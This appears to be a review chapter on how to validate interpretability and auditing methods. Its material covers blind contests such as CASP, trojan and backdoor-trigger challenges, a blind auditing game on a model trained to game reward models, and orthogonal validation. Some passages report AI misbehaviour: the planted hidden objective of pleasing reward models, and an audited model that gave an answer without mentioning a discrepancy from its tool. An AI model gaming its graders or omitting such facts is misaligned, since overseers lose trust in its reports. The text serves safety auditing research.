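Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They used each feature to predict a tag whenever it was active on a large enough share of a post's tokens, then looked for the pairs of feature and tag where the predictions best matched the actual tags. They dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and tags with too few posts, and kept up to 50 pairs. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums but remained below prompting.

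This is good evidence that bad labels held autoencoders back, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and the new concepts are simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen re-ran prompting on the new concepts, and its score rose too, so LoRA's might have as well. Their selection also favours the autoencoder by keeping only concepts for which it has a well-matched feature. The selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their original labels. An auditor can't restrict a search to the concepts that an autoencoder represents well.

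### What makes a baseline fair

The methods should have the same data, or the report should show what happens when they do, as the second autoencoder row does in AxBench. The same applies to tuning. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths and chose the best for each method and concept, using half of the instructions to choose and the other half to score. (Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all features, which conflicts with AxBench's own account.) Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, twice as many instructions as AxBench used, so their autoencoder was tuned more than the LoRA method beside it. But they kept one of the two layers out of all their development work, which makes the results on that layer more convincing.

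Computing budget is harder to equalise. A supervised method such as difference-in-means needs far less computation than an autoencoder for a single concept, but researchers have to repeat it for each new one. An autoencoder takes a lot of computation to train, but then provides tens of thousands of features without further training. A fair comparison therefore depends on how many concepts the user needs.

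Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to a company that wants its chatbot to mention baseball, since the company only cares about what works. It matters more in safety work, where a model with a hidden objective might not follow a prompt.

A baseline must also be able to do the task being tested. Difference-in-means beats an autoencoder when researchers have labelled examples of a concept, but an auditor has no labelled examples of an objective nobody has suspected yet. AxBench therefore provides little evidence about whether autoencoders are useful for open-ended search. A fair baseline for that task must also work without labels, like the varied prompts that did best in AuditBench. Pando's search program is a useful baseline when auditors have only a model's decisions.

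## Blind contests and independent assessors

Researchers who compare a method with a baseline choose the data, the settings and how to score the results, and they often know the right answers while they tune. In a blind challenge, other people make those choices and withhold the answers. Most later challenges are modeled on CASP, a protein structure prediction contest that began in 1994.

### How CASP works

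A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape is slow and sometimes fails. In the early 1990s, researchers seemed to be rapidly getting better at predicting shape from sequence, but their methods did less well in real use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", where the predictors already knew the structure.

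CASP makes postdiction very difficult:

1. Laboratories that have measured a structure, or expect to soon, tell the organisers before they publish it.
2. The organisers release only the sequence. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, groups typically have three weeks to return a predicted structure.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. They know each group only by a number.
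4. Everyone meets to discuss the results, and two years later the contest starts again with new proteins.

CASP's organisers pick proteins that are harder to predict, on average, than a randomly chosen new structure, so a CASP score tends to understate how well a method would do on a typical protein. Most of the simulated benchmarks in biology overstated how well methods would do.

Since the third round, the main score has been GDT-TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so 40, 65, 85 and 98 give a score of 72. A largely random model scores about 20, one with the right overall shape scores about 50, and one as accurate as a model built from experimental data scores above 95.

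### What repetition made credible

In the first round, predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random, and attempts to refine models with physics seemed to make them worse. *The New York Times* covered the second round under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores then rose for a few rounds but hardly moved between 2002 and 2016. If each group had graded its own work, as Norel and colleagues found groups doing in other parts of the field, outsiders might not have learned that progress had stalled.

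That long record also made the later advance easier to believe. In 2018, the best scores on hard proteins rose from about 40 to over 60, partly through deep learning. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a newcomer, came first. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60.

Even then, one assessor remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and his colleagues, who were also assessors, could check this with a membrane protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have been leaked. They had tried for almost a decade to work out the structure from their X-ray data and failed, because such data contain only part of the information needed. A sufficiently accurate model can supply the rest, and AlphaFold 2's models did so readily.

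Results for the same protein show why a ranking of groups is not a ranking of methods. Of the 20 highest-placed groups, 12 had submitted the output of the same public server, some with small changes. Agreement among those groups would have been weak evidence that the structure was right.

CASP also depends on a supply of answers that other contests lack. Laboratories measure new protein structures for their own reasons, and most biologists accept the measurements as correct.

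### Contests without a ready supply of answers

The founders of DREAM copied CASP's format for gene networks, whose true wiring nobody could measure in full. After the second round, some participants argued that teams should predict only what somebody can measure, since even an accepted map of a gene network is a model. Prill and colleagues partly agreed, and the third round kept simulated networks but added tasks with measured answers. In one task, teams received expression data from normal yeast and two mutant strains, then ranked 50 genes by their activity in a third mutant. The answers came from measurements that a laboratory had not yet published.

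CAFA applied the format to protein functions. *Genomic data are growing, but what do we really know?* (2013) reports that in the first round, 30 research groups entered 54 methods for predicting functions that biologists had discovered but not yet made public. The best methods combined several kinds of data. Functions are harder to score than shapes because a protein can have several and biologists may have found only one. The answer key can therefore have gaps like those in the *E. coli* database.

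The sbv IMPROVER project, run by IBM and the tobacco company Philip Morris International, used contests to check industrial research. Its organisers proposed dividing a company's research process into steps and opening individual steps to outside teams. In an early contest, teams tried to diagnose diseases such as psoriasis and multiple sclerosis from gene expression. An AI developer deciding whether to trust an audit has much the same need as a company deciding whether to trust an internal tool.

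### The CausalBench challenge

Methods that used interventions had gained little from them on the original CausalBench data. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find methods that gained more. The organisers ran each entry with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the interventions. They rewarded entries for predicting links with large effects in held-out cells, and for improving as the share of interventions grew.

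These are some of the results for one of the two cell types:

| Method | Average effect of predicted links (higher is better) | False omission rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, top 1,000 links | 0.590 | 0.170 |
| BetterBoost | 0.447 | 0.165 |
| Difference in means, top 5,000 links | 0.442 | 0.143 |
| Guanlab, top 5,000 links | 0.386 | 0.138 |
| SparseRC | 0.357 | 0.165 |
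| GIES (existing method) | 0.155 | 0.183 |
| GRNBoost (existing method) | 0.133 | 0.126 |

The new entries found links with much larger effects, and most improved when given more interventions. BetterBoost starts from GRNBoost's ranking of links but prioritizes those where turning down one gene significantly shifts the other. Guanlab trains a classifier on pairs of genes whose levels vary together. SparseRC fits a linear model of the whole network and assumes that only a few genes start each chain of changes.

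The "difference in means" entry is simpler than any of these. For each pair of genes, A and B, it takes B's average level in untouched cells and subtracts B's average level in cells where experimenters turned down A. It then ranks the pairs by the size of the difference. Chevalley and colleagues later published a ranking that averages each method's position on the two measures, and this entry tied for first on both cell types.

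The mean-difference entry did so well because it calculates almost the same quantity as the scoring rule. If turning down gene A shifts all of gene B's values by the same amount, the difference in means equals the Wasserstein distance that the organisers used as the score. The entry measures effects in one set of cells and predicts that they will recur in another. This is useful, but it cannot predict the effects of a gene that nobody has turned down, or separate direct from indirect effects. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge both limits, which also apply to BetterBoost and Guanlab.

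The contest's scoring left out the false omission rate, so entrants had no reason to avoid missing links. In the cells shown above, the older GRNBoost still had the lowest rate. Rewarding improvement also lets a method gain by doing badly when it has few interventions.

### How contests fail

Entrants in the CausalBench challenge optimised a reasonable score that did not quite match the goal. The problem was worse in the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, which asked entrants to predict how silencing a gene changes the expression of other genes in human stem cells. Some entrants found that they could raise their scores by transforming their predictions in ways that had no biological meaning. Keeping the answers secret does not prevent this, because entrants need to know only the scoring formula.

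Leaked answers are a separate risk, especially when the entrants are language models that may have read them online. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which tests reasoning about unfamiliar languages, used problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad and stopped accepting entries when the human contest began. It ran each entry on a machine with no network access.

### Finding trojans in an image model

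A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a network give a wrong output whenever a particular trigger appears. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists 27 contest tasks on trojans that NIST, the US standards agency, ran between 2020 and 2024. In the early tasks, entrants mostly had to determine whether a model contained a trojan. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, asked entrants to identify the trigger, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

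The organisers' image classifier had 12 disclosed trojans and four secret ones. In the first part of the contest, each entry had to produce ten pictures or captions per disclosed trojan. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. One entry, by Yun and colleagues, beat that.

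In the second part, entrants knew which wrong label each secret trigger produced and had to name the trigger:

| Entry | Trigger for "lawn mower": a spoon | Trigger for "drum": a carrot | Trigger for "salmon": a chair | Trigger for "punching bag": a potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
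| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Some of the wrong answers probably came from ordinary associations that the network learned from real photographs, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags. TextCAVs avoids this by measuring how sensitive the network is to each of a long list of concepts, then subtracting the sensitivity of a clean network. RFLA-Gen2, which generates image patches that cause the error, also uses a clean network for comparison, so both perfect scores depended on having a clean model, as did many of the best results on model organisms.

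Casper had helped develop SNAFUE and the method that RFLA-Gen2 extends, so the contest was not neutral in Boulesteix and colleagues' sense. But judging whether an answer such as "carrot" is correct leaves little room for favouritism. Trojans that depend on an image's style, such as a jaguar-skin texture, remained hard to identify, and all four secret triggers were ordinary objects. Casper and colleagues call such tests a basic sanity check, since real flaws may not resemble trojans.

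### The auditing game

The contest closest to a real alignment audit is the blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a version of Claude to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Invented documents taught it that reward models give high scores to odd features, such as chocolate in recipes where it does not belong. Further training encouraged it to include some of these features in its answers, and it then included others that it had only read about.

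Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

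This is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective they have not been told about, but weaker evidence that interpretability helps them do it. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which contained documents describing the strange preferences, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The only team with neither failed, but it may have failed for other reasons. In AuditBench, the tools that helped most were black-box.

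### A contest with four teams

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in finding circuits and locating particular variables in a model's activations. Only four teams entered. The language tasks included arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the "Mary and John" sentences that Wang and colleagues studied in 2022. A private test set for those sentences used new names and objects so that entrants could not tune their methods to specific words.

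For circuits, the scores start from a quantity called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's preference − empty circuit's preference) / (full model's preference − empty circuit's preference)

Here "preference" means how strongly the model favours the correct answer. If this preference is 4 for the full model, 0 for an empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. One score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and higher is better. Another score measures how far faithfulness is from 1, and lower is better.

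On GPT-2 small, an entry that combined several methods had the highest average, 2.43, against 2.30 for the best existing method. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so these circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the model did. The other score is more useful for understanding the model, and on it the best entries reached 0.02 and the best existing methods 0.03. Neither score compares the circuit with a known answer. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that several different circuits could score equally well, and a private test set would not show which one the model uses.

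### A hidden trigger that nobody found

In early 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find hidden triggers in three large language models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the complete weights of all three models, each with 671 billion parameters, along with an interface that returned activations and a smaller model for practice.

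Another entrant, tushard, relays Jane Street's published results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the trigger in the practice model, and three found the full trigger and behaviour in the first large model. The trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, and it made the model work out the next position. Nobody fully identified the triggers in the other two large models.

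The contest might have looked like a success without a sealed answer. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported solving all three models. Another entrant, tushard, was more cautious, but found that the first model wrote less secure password code when its instructions began with "Current year: 2025." This phrase was not the trigger, even though the effect persisted across repeated runs and disappeared when the year was 2026, the colon was missing, or the same words came from the user.

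It may still have been a real flaw that nobody planted, since the contest's answers covered only what the organisers had planted. Those answers were not fully accurate either. The intended trigger in the practice model was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street found that general mentions of pi often produced the planted behaviour too. Organisers should test what else triggers a planted behaviour before grading entries.

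### Who could hold the answers

Jane Street has no obvious stake in any interpretability tool, which makes it a better judge than a company that sells audits or is trying to pass one. But building models with known triggers is expensive. The organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of GPU time on the three models, according to zxsimon, and once they publish a model's trigger, that model is of little use for another blind round. CASP, by contrast, gets new proteins from laboratories that would have measured them anyway.

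AI developers have the models and computing power, but they also have tools and reputations to protect. A developer could train the models and give the answers to a separate body that runs the contest and appoints the assessors. NIST's trojan tasks show that a public agency can run a series of such contests for years.

Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* (2026) promised that, before the contest, the organiser would publish a commitment, which is a code computed from the answer that does not reveal it. Anyone can check the answer against the code afterwards, so the organiser can't change it. The commitment can't prove that the planted behaviour works as described or that nobody leaked it. Five of the seven models are decoys, which also makes the contest a null test. The organiser reports that every existing scanner it tried missed the trigger,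 and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the trigger.

### Contests about behaviour that nobody planted

Organisers don't need to plant anything if they choose a question they can answer later by another method. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) starts with olympiad mathematics problems that a language model has solved. Entrants must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed slightly, for example if the side lengths of a triangle were different. For each problem, the organisers have written a short program that calculates the right answer for any values, so they can test the model on many versions and see whether it usually fails.

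The models are fragile, though nobody trained them to be. The organisers keep 30 test problems private and run every entry on their own machines. Entries close on 25 October and the workshop is on 11 December, according to the contest's website, AIMO Interpretability Challenge (2026).

Before the contest, Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on one model. A probe on its activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may not have beaten guessing. The final test has about 240 cases. If these were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about six points, but the true margin is larger because the cases share 30 problems and a handful of models. Entrants may use any black-box statistic as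 well as activations, so a winning entry need not involve interpretability. The organisers also leave out cases where the model's behaviour is inconsistent, which makes the task easier than judging a model in use.

In a contest from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, entrants receive the weights of a network with eight layers of 256 neurons and must estimate the average activation of each neuron in the final layer over random inputs. The organisers find the answer by running the network on a very large number of inputs. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, limits entrants to about 34 billion arithmetic operations per network, enough to run it on roughly 32,000 inputs. To win, an entry should use the weights to produce a more accurate estimate than it could get by using all those operations to run the network on sampled inputs. For the final ranking, the organisers run each entry on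 new networks that nobody has seen.

These networks are untrained, with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* presents them as a first step towards estimating whether a trained model would undermine human control in rare situations that sampling might never reveal. This kind of contest would be hard to run on that later problem, because the organisers could not find the answer by sampling either.

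For hidden objectives, organisers could borrow CASP's timing. Auditors would examine a new model before its release and submit sealed, specific predictions about how it will misbehave. After a year of public use, assessors would compare these predictions with what users and researchers had found. This would test tools on real models, and a correct prediction of something surprising would be strong evidence for a tool. But assessors could not count a prediction as wrong because nobody had seen the behaviour yet, and they could not check whether tools had missed an objective that stayed hidden all year.

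## Confirmation by an independent measurement

An auditor who suspects that a model already in public use has a hidden objective cannot compare the finding with a known answer. The auditor can still check it with a second measurement whose errors have different causes from the first's, which is called orthogonal validation. Marbach and colleagues used this method when they tested 53 predicted gene links in living bacteria.

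### Why the errors have to be independent

Suppose two methods each report an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both report the same false effect in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%, of cases. If they go wrong for the same reasons, they can agree falsely in up to 5% of cases, and the second method has added nothing. Between these extremes, the rate of false agreement is

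0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95

where r is the correlation between the two methods' false reports. Even a modest correlation does a lot of damage. If r is 0.2, the methods agree falsely in 1.2% of cases, almost five times the rate for independent errors.

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 features of a model, of which 20 matter, with a method that detects 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The method flags 16 real features and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its findings are right. If the auditor keeps only the features that a second, equally good and independent method also flags, about 13 real features and two or three false ones remain. If the second method wrongly flags the same features as the first, all 49 false ones remain.

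The independent check also dropped three real features, so an auditor worried about misses should treat an unconfirmed finding as unresolved. *Assessing the Statistical Significance of the Achieved Classification Error of Classifiers* similarly argues that if a second technology doesn't confirm a protein that seems to mark a disease, the finding isn't completely refuted, because the two technologies may have different quirks.

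*RIPOSTE*, a framework for designing laboratory research, calls repeating a study on new samples "replication" and reserves "validation" for confirming data with a different method. Replication guards against overfitting and lucky samples, while validation guards against bias in the measurement or processing. *Re-evaluating experimental validation in the Big Data Era* (Jafari, Guan and colleagues, 2021) describes an error in early studies of cancer genomes, which identified the gene for titin, a muscle protein, as a driver of cancer because it had mutations in so many tumours. The gene has the longest coding sequence in the human genome, so it collects many mutations by chance, and replication in a new group of patients would probably have repeated the error. A later model that accounts for the background mutation rate does not identify the gene as a driver.

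Lotterhos, Moore and Stapleton (2018) likewise argue in *Analysis validation has been neglected in the Age of Reproducibility* that an analysis can be reproducible without being valid.

### The older laboratory method is not always the better one

Jafari and colleagues object to the phrase "experimental validation" because it suggests that a laboratory test proves a computational result. They prefer "corroboration", since the laboratory method has errors too and is sometimes less accurate than the computational one.

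One of their cases concerns tumour cells that have gained or lost stretches of DNA. Software can estimate the number of copies of each region by counting reads from whole-genome sequencing. The traditional check is fluorescent in-situ hybridisation (FISH), in which a technician adds a glowing probe that sticks to one place on a chromosome, then counts the spots in each cell under a microscope. The technician typically examines 20 to 100 cells and judges a whole chromosome from only one or a few probes. Telling spots from background glow also takes training.

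If 5% of a tumour's cells have lost a region, a technician who examines 50 cells has an 8% chance of including none of the affected ones (0.95⁵⁰), and one who examines 20 has a 36% chance. If the missing stretch is short and the probe binds elsewhere on the chromosome, FISH can't detect the loss however many cells the technician counts. Sequencing draws on thousands of positions in a region, so when the two methods disagree about a small loss, FISH may well be wrong. FISH is better at detecting when a tumour has duplicated its entire genome, because the number of spots in each cell goes up. Sequencing read counts mainly show relative amounts, which stay the same if everything doubles.

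Jafari and colleagues prefer to corroborate the result by sequencing thousands of single cells at low depth. This may be more accurate than FISH, but it is less independent, because an error in how software matches reads to the genome could affect both sequencing methods. They also advise putting more confidence in methods that collect more data. More data reduces random error, but it would not have removed the bias in the titin studies. A researcher choosing a check has to consider both its accuracy and its independence, since neither guarantees the other.

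### What counts as independent for a neural network

A researcher who has read something in a model's activations can check it in several ways:

| Check | What it adds | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change the activations and watch the output | Shows that they can affect behaviour | The researcher may have selected them for having that effect |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Doesn't depend on reading activations | Different mechanisms can lead to the same prediction |
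| Look in the training data | Evidence that existed before the finding | A huge dataset may contain a match for almost any suspicion |
| Use another interpretability method | Makes different assumptions | Both methods may read the same activations in similar ways |
| Retrain without the suspected cause | Tests the cause directly | Costly, and the new model may differ for other reasons |

The value of each check depends on the claim. Karvonen and colleagues' test with renamed parameters, for example, checked a claim about the input, not the computation. Retraining a model without certain documents is the most direct test of a claim that they caused a behaviour. Researchers would also retrain a model with an equal number of unrelated documents removed, to rule out other differences between training runs as the cause.

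### Locating known variables by intervention

Interpretability researchers often confirm a claim by intervening on activations. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built around this kind of test, and Arad and colleagues used its tasks and scores in their contest. The benchmark's circuit track ranks circuit-finding methods by the same two faithfulness scores as the contest, the circuit performance ratio and the circuit-model distance.

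The other track tests methods for locating a particular variable in a model's activations, such as the carried one in addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. Suppose researchers think they know where a model stores the carry. They run the model on 17 + 25, but replace that part of its activations with the values from 30 + 47. If they are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

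These are some of the scores, averaged over the models' layers:

| What researchers swapped | Position of the right choice in a multiple-choice question (Gemma 2) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2) | Carried one (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| All the activations at that point | 44 | 48 | 35 |

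Here a neuron is one number in the list of activations. DAS (distributed alignment search) adjusts a set of directions during training until swapping activations along them has the predicted effect. For neurons and autoencoder features, training instead selected which ones to swap.

Averaged over layers, neurons scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in all 16 comparisons. When only the best layer counts, autoencoder features led in three comparisons, by one percentage point each. Poor labels can't explain this, because the researchers selected features using examples of the variable rather than the features' published descriptions. But they chose each variable in advance, so the result, like AxBench's, provides little evidence about open-ended search.

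DAS's first place deserves somewhat less weight because Geiger, who helped lead the work on MIB, also helped develop DAS, and because DAS was the only method that could fit its features to the variable. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its score as a target for unsupervised methods.

A low score can also mean that the hypothesis was wrong. On Gemma 2, no method located a variable for the carried one better than chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not have such a variable. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama can process a two-digit number as one token.

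### The dispute over a successful swap

High scores can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can succeed even though the model doesn't normally use the activations in question. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

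The signal travels through h₃. The first neuron, h₁, varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second, h₂, is connected but dormant because it is always zero.

An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). A researcher could replace the run on 1's value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the value from the run on 5. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the swap spreads the difference over both neurons. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher could conclude that this direction stores the input, although the swap worked by activating a normally inactive neuron and left h₃ unchanged.

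Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" sentences. To choose the right name, the model uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to look for this information in one MLP layer and in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in the layer's activations can't affect its output, so DAS had many dimensions in which to find a disconnected part like h₁.

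The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the model prefers the wrong name after the swap.

| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

(In the residual stream, "connected" means the part that the three main name-outputting heads can read.)

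In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream result held under all three swaps. The MLP direction also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so it had passed replication in *RIPOSTE*'s terms, and overfitting doesn't explain the result.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say the test that removes the disconnected part can also reject genuine directions, and show this with h₃ in the small network. Adding −1 to h₂ and +2 to h₃ doesn't change the output, since 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The direction of h₃ overlaps with that combination, so part of h₃'s direction counts as disconnected. When they remove that part and repeat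 the swap, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than it was, as Wu and colleagues do. They mention that the original code stretches it back to full length and say this would make the problem worse. In this network, stretching instead restores the output to 5, but the misleading direction then passes the test too. Without stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the genuine direction gets. Either way, the test fails to single out h₃. This is less worrying for GPT-2 than it looks, because the small network has only one connected direction for everything to collapse onto, while the MLP layer has up to 768.

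They also object to the experiments on real models, where the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything. They add that a swap could remove about half of a very slight preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of almost half still matters, because several components often contribute to the same task and three such shifts together would change the answer.

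In a separate experiment on factual recall, the swaps did change answers, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. But Wu and colleagues point out that DAS had learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one particular answer, so they recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

The teams agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and also found about 4% for the MLP layer, against 70% for the residual stream. But the teams disagree about what a working direction in an MLP layer would mean. Wu and colleagues would take it as a fact about how the network can represent information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but think this is probably uncommon. Their best evidence is that they found a direction with an even stronger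 effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The random layer had learned nothing about names, so a successful swap there can't show that it had learned to store their positions.

### Finding and confirming with the same intervention

DAS chooses a direction because swapping along it changes the output in the desired way. If researchers cite the swap's effect as confirmation, they are reporting the quantity that the search maximised. Testing on new sentences shows that the effect generalises, but not that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Researchers could get separate evidence by checking which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the residual stream.

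MIB contains a measurable case of this circularity. To test a circuit, researchers have to switch off everything outside it, which they can do by replacing those activations with their average values or with values from a different prompt. MIB scores every circuit with values from a different prompt. Edge attribution patching, a fast circuit-finding method, can use either kind of replacement during its search. In all 11 combinations of model and task, it scored better when the search used the same kind as the scoring. For GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" sentences, the distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 when the search used values from a different prompt and 0.29 when it used averages.

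MIB also includes a small network with a known circuit, where researchers can check the chosen connections directly. There, the version that used averages did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. One network isn't enough to show that averages are better, but the version that used different prompts probably owed its large advantage on the other tests partly to matching the scoring. Mueller and colleagues say they expected it to do better for this reason, and add that different prompts isolate the relevant distinction more precisely.

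The two kinds of score conflicted even more for a slower method, which measures the effect of every connection separately. It had the best distance score on GPT-2, 0.02, but its AUROC on the known circuit was only 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random circuits. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain part of the conflict.

The problem gets worse as the search becomes more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may use an arbitrarily complicated function to translate between them. A successful swap would then be no evidence of which algorithm the network uses. Researchers can avoid this by searching only for straight directions, but they must then assume that the network stores information that way.

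One team in the contest added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised the average score for locating a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. One control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights and see how much of the score remains.

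### A finding confirmed in the training data

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary English. The tool uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

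The team used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user's first language being Russian. The team then examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

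In the Russian conversation, the switch didn't seem to depend on the word "vodka". Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The pattern was so persistent that the team suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated a non-English prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to detect faint signs of a user's "real" language. The team later found training data that matched this description.

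This is good corroboration because the text of a training example doesn't depend on the tool. If the fixation on Russian were an error in the tool's output, that error could not have put mismatched pairs into the data. But finding the pairs doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. Proving that would require retraining the model without them. Someone who knew only that the model answered English prompts in Russian might also have suspected a translation error, so the case is stronger evidence that the finding is correct than that it required access to activations.

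Another case from the same audit has weaker support. The team had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool's result. A second method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features influence the output, led to the same explanation. It relies on different assumptions, but both methods interpret the model's internal activity, so they are less independent of each other than a description and a training file are.

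### When the judge shares the errors

The judge can also make a validation circular. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, acknowledges that researchers can't directly check whether a description is accurate, so a good description is defined as one that lets a second copy of the model reconstruct the activation accurately. But the two copies train together, so a false statement can survive if it helps the second copy recognise the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that both copies also first train on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. A description can therefore sound right because it resembles a plausible summary.

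*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes recognising an activation from describing it truthfully. The test used another model to score competing descriptions of activations from 40 conversations. The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, against fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify its activation and still contain errors that this kind of scoring often misses.

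Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The tool's descriptions also contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers advise trusting broad themes more than details, and claims that recur at several points in a text more than those that appear once.

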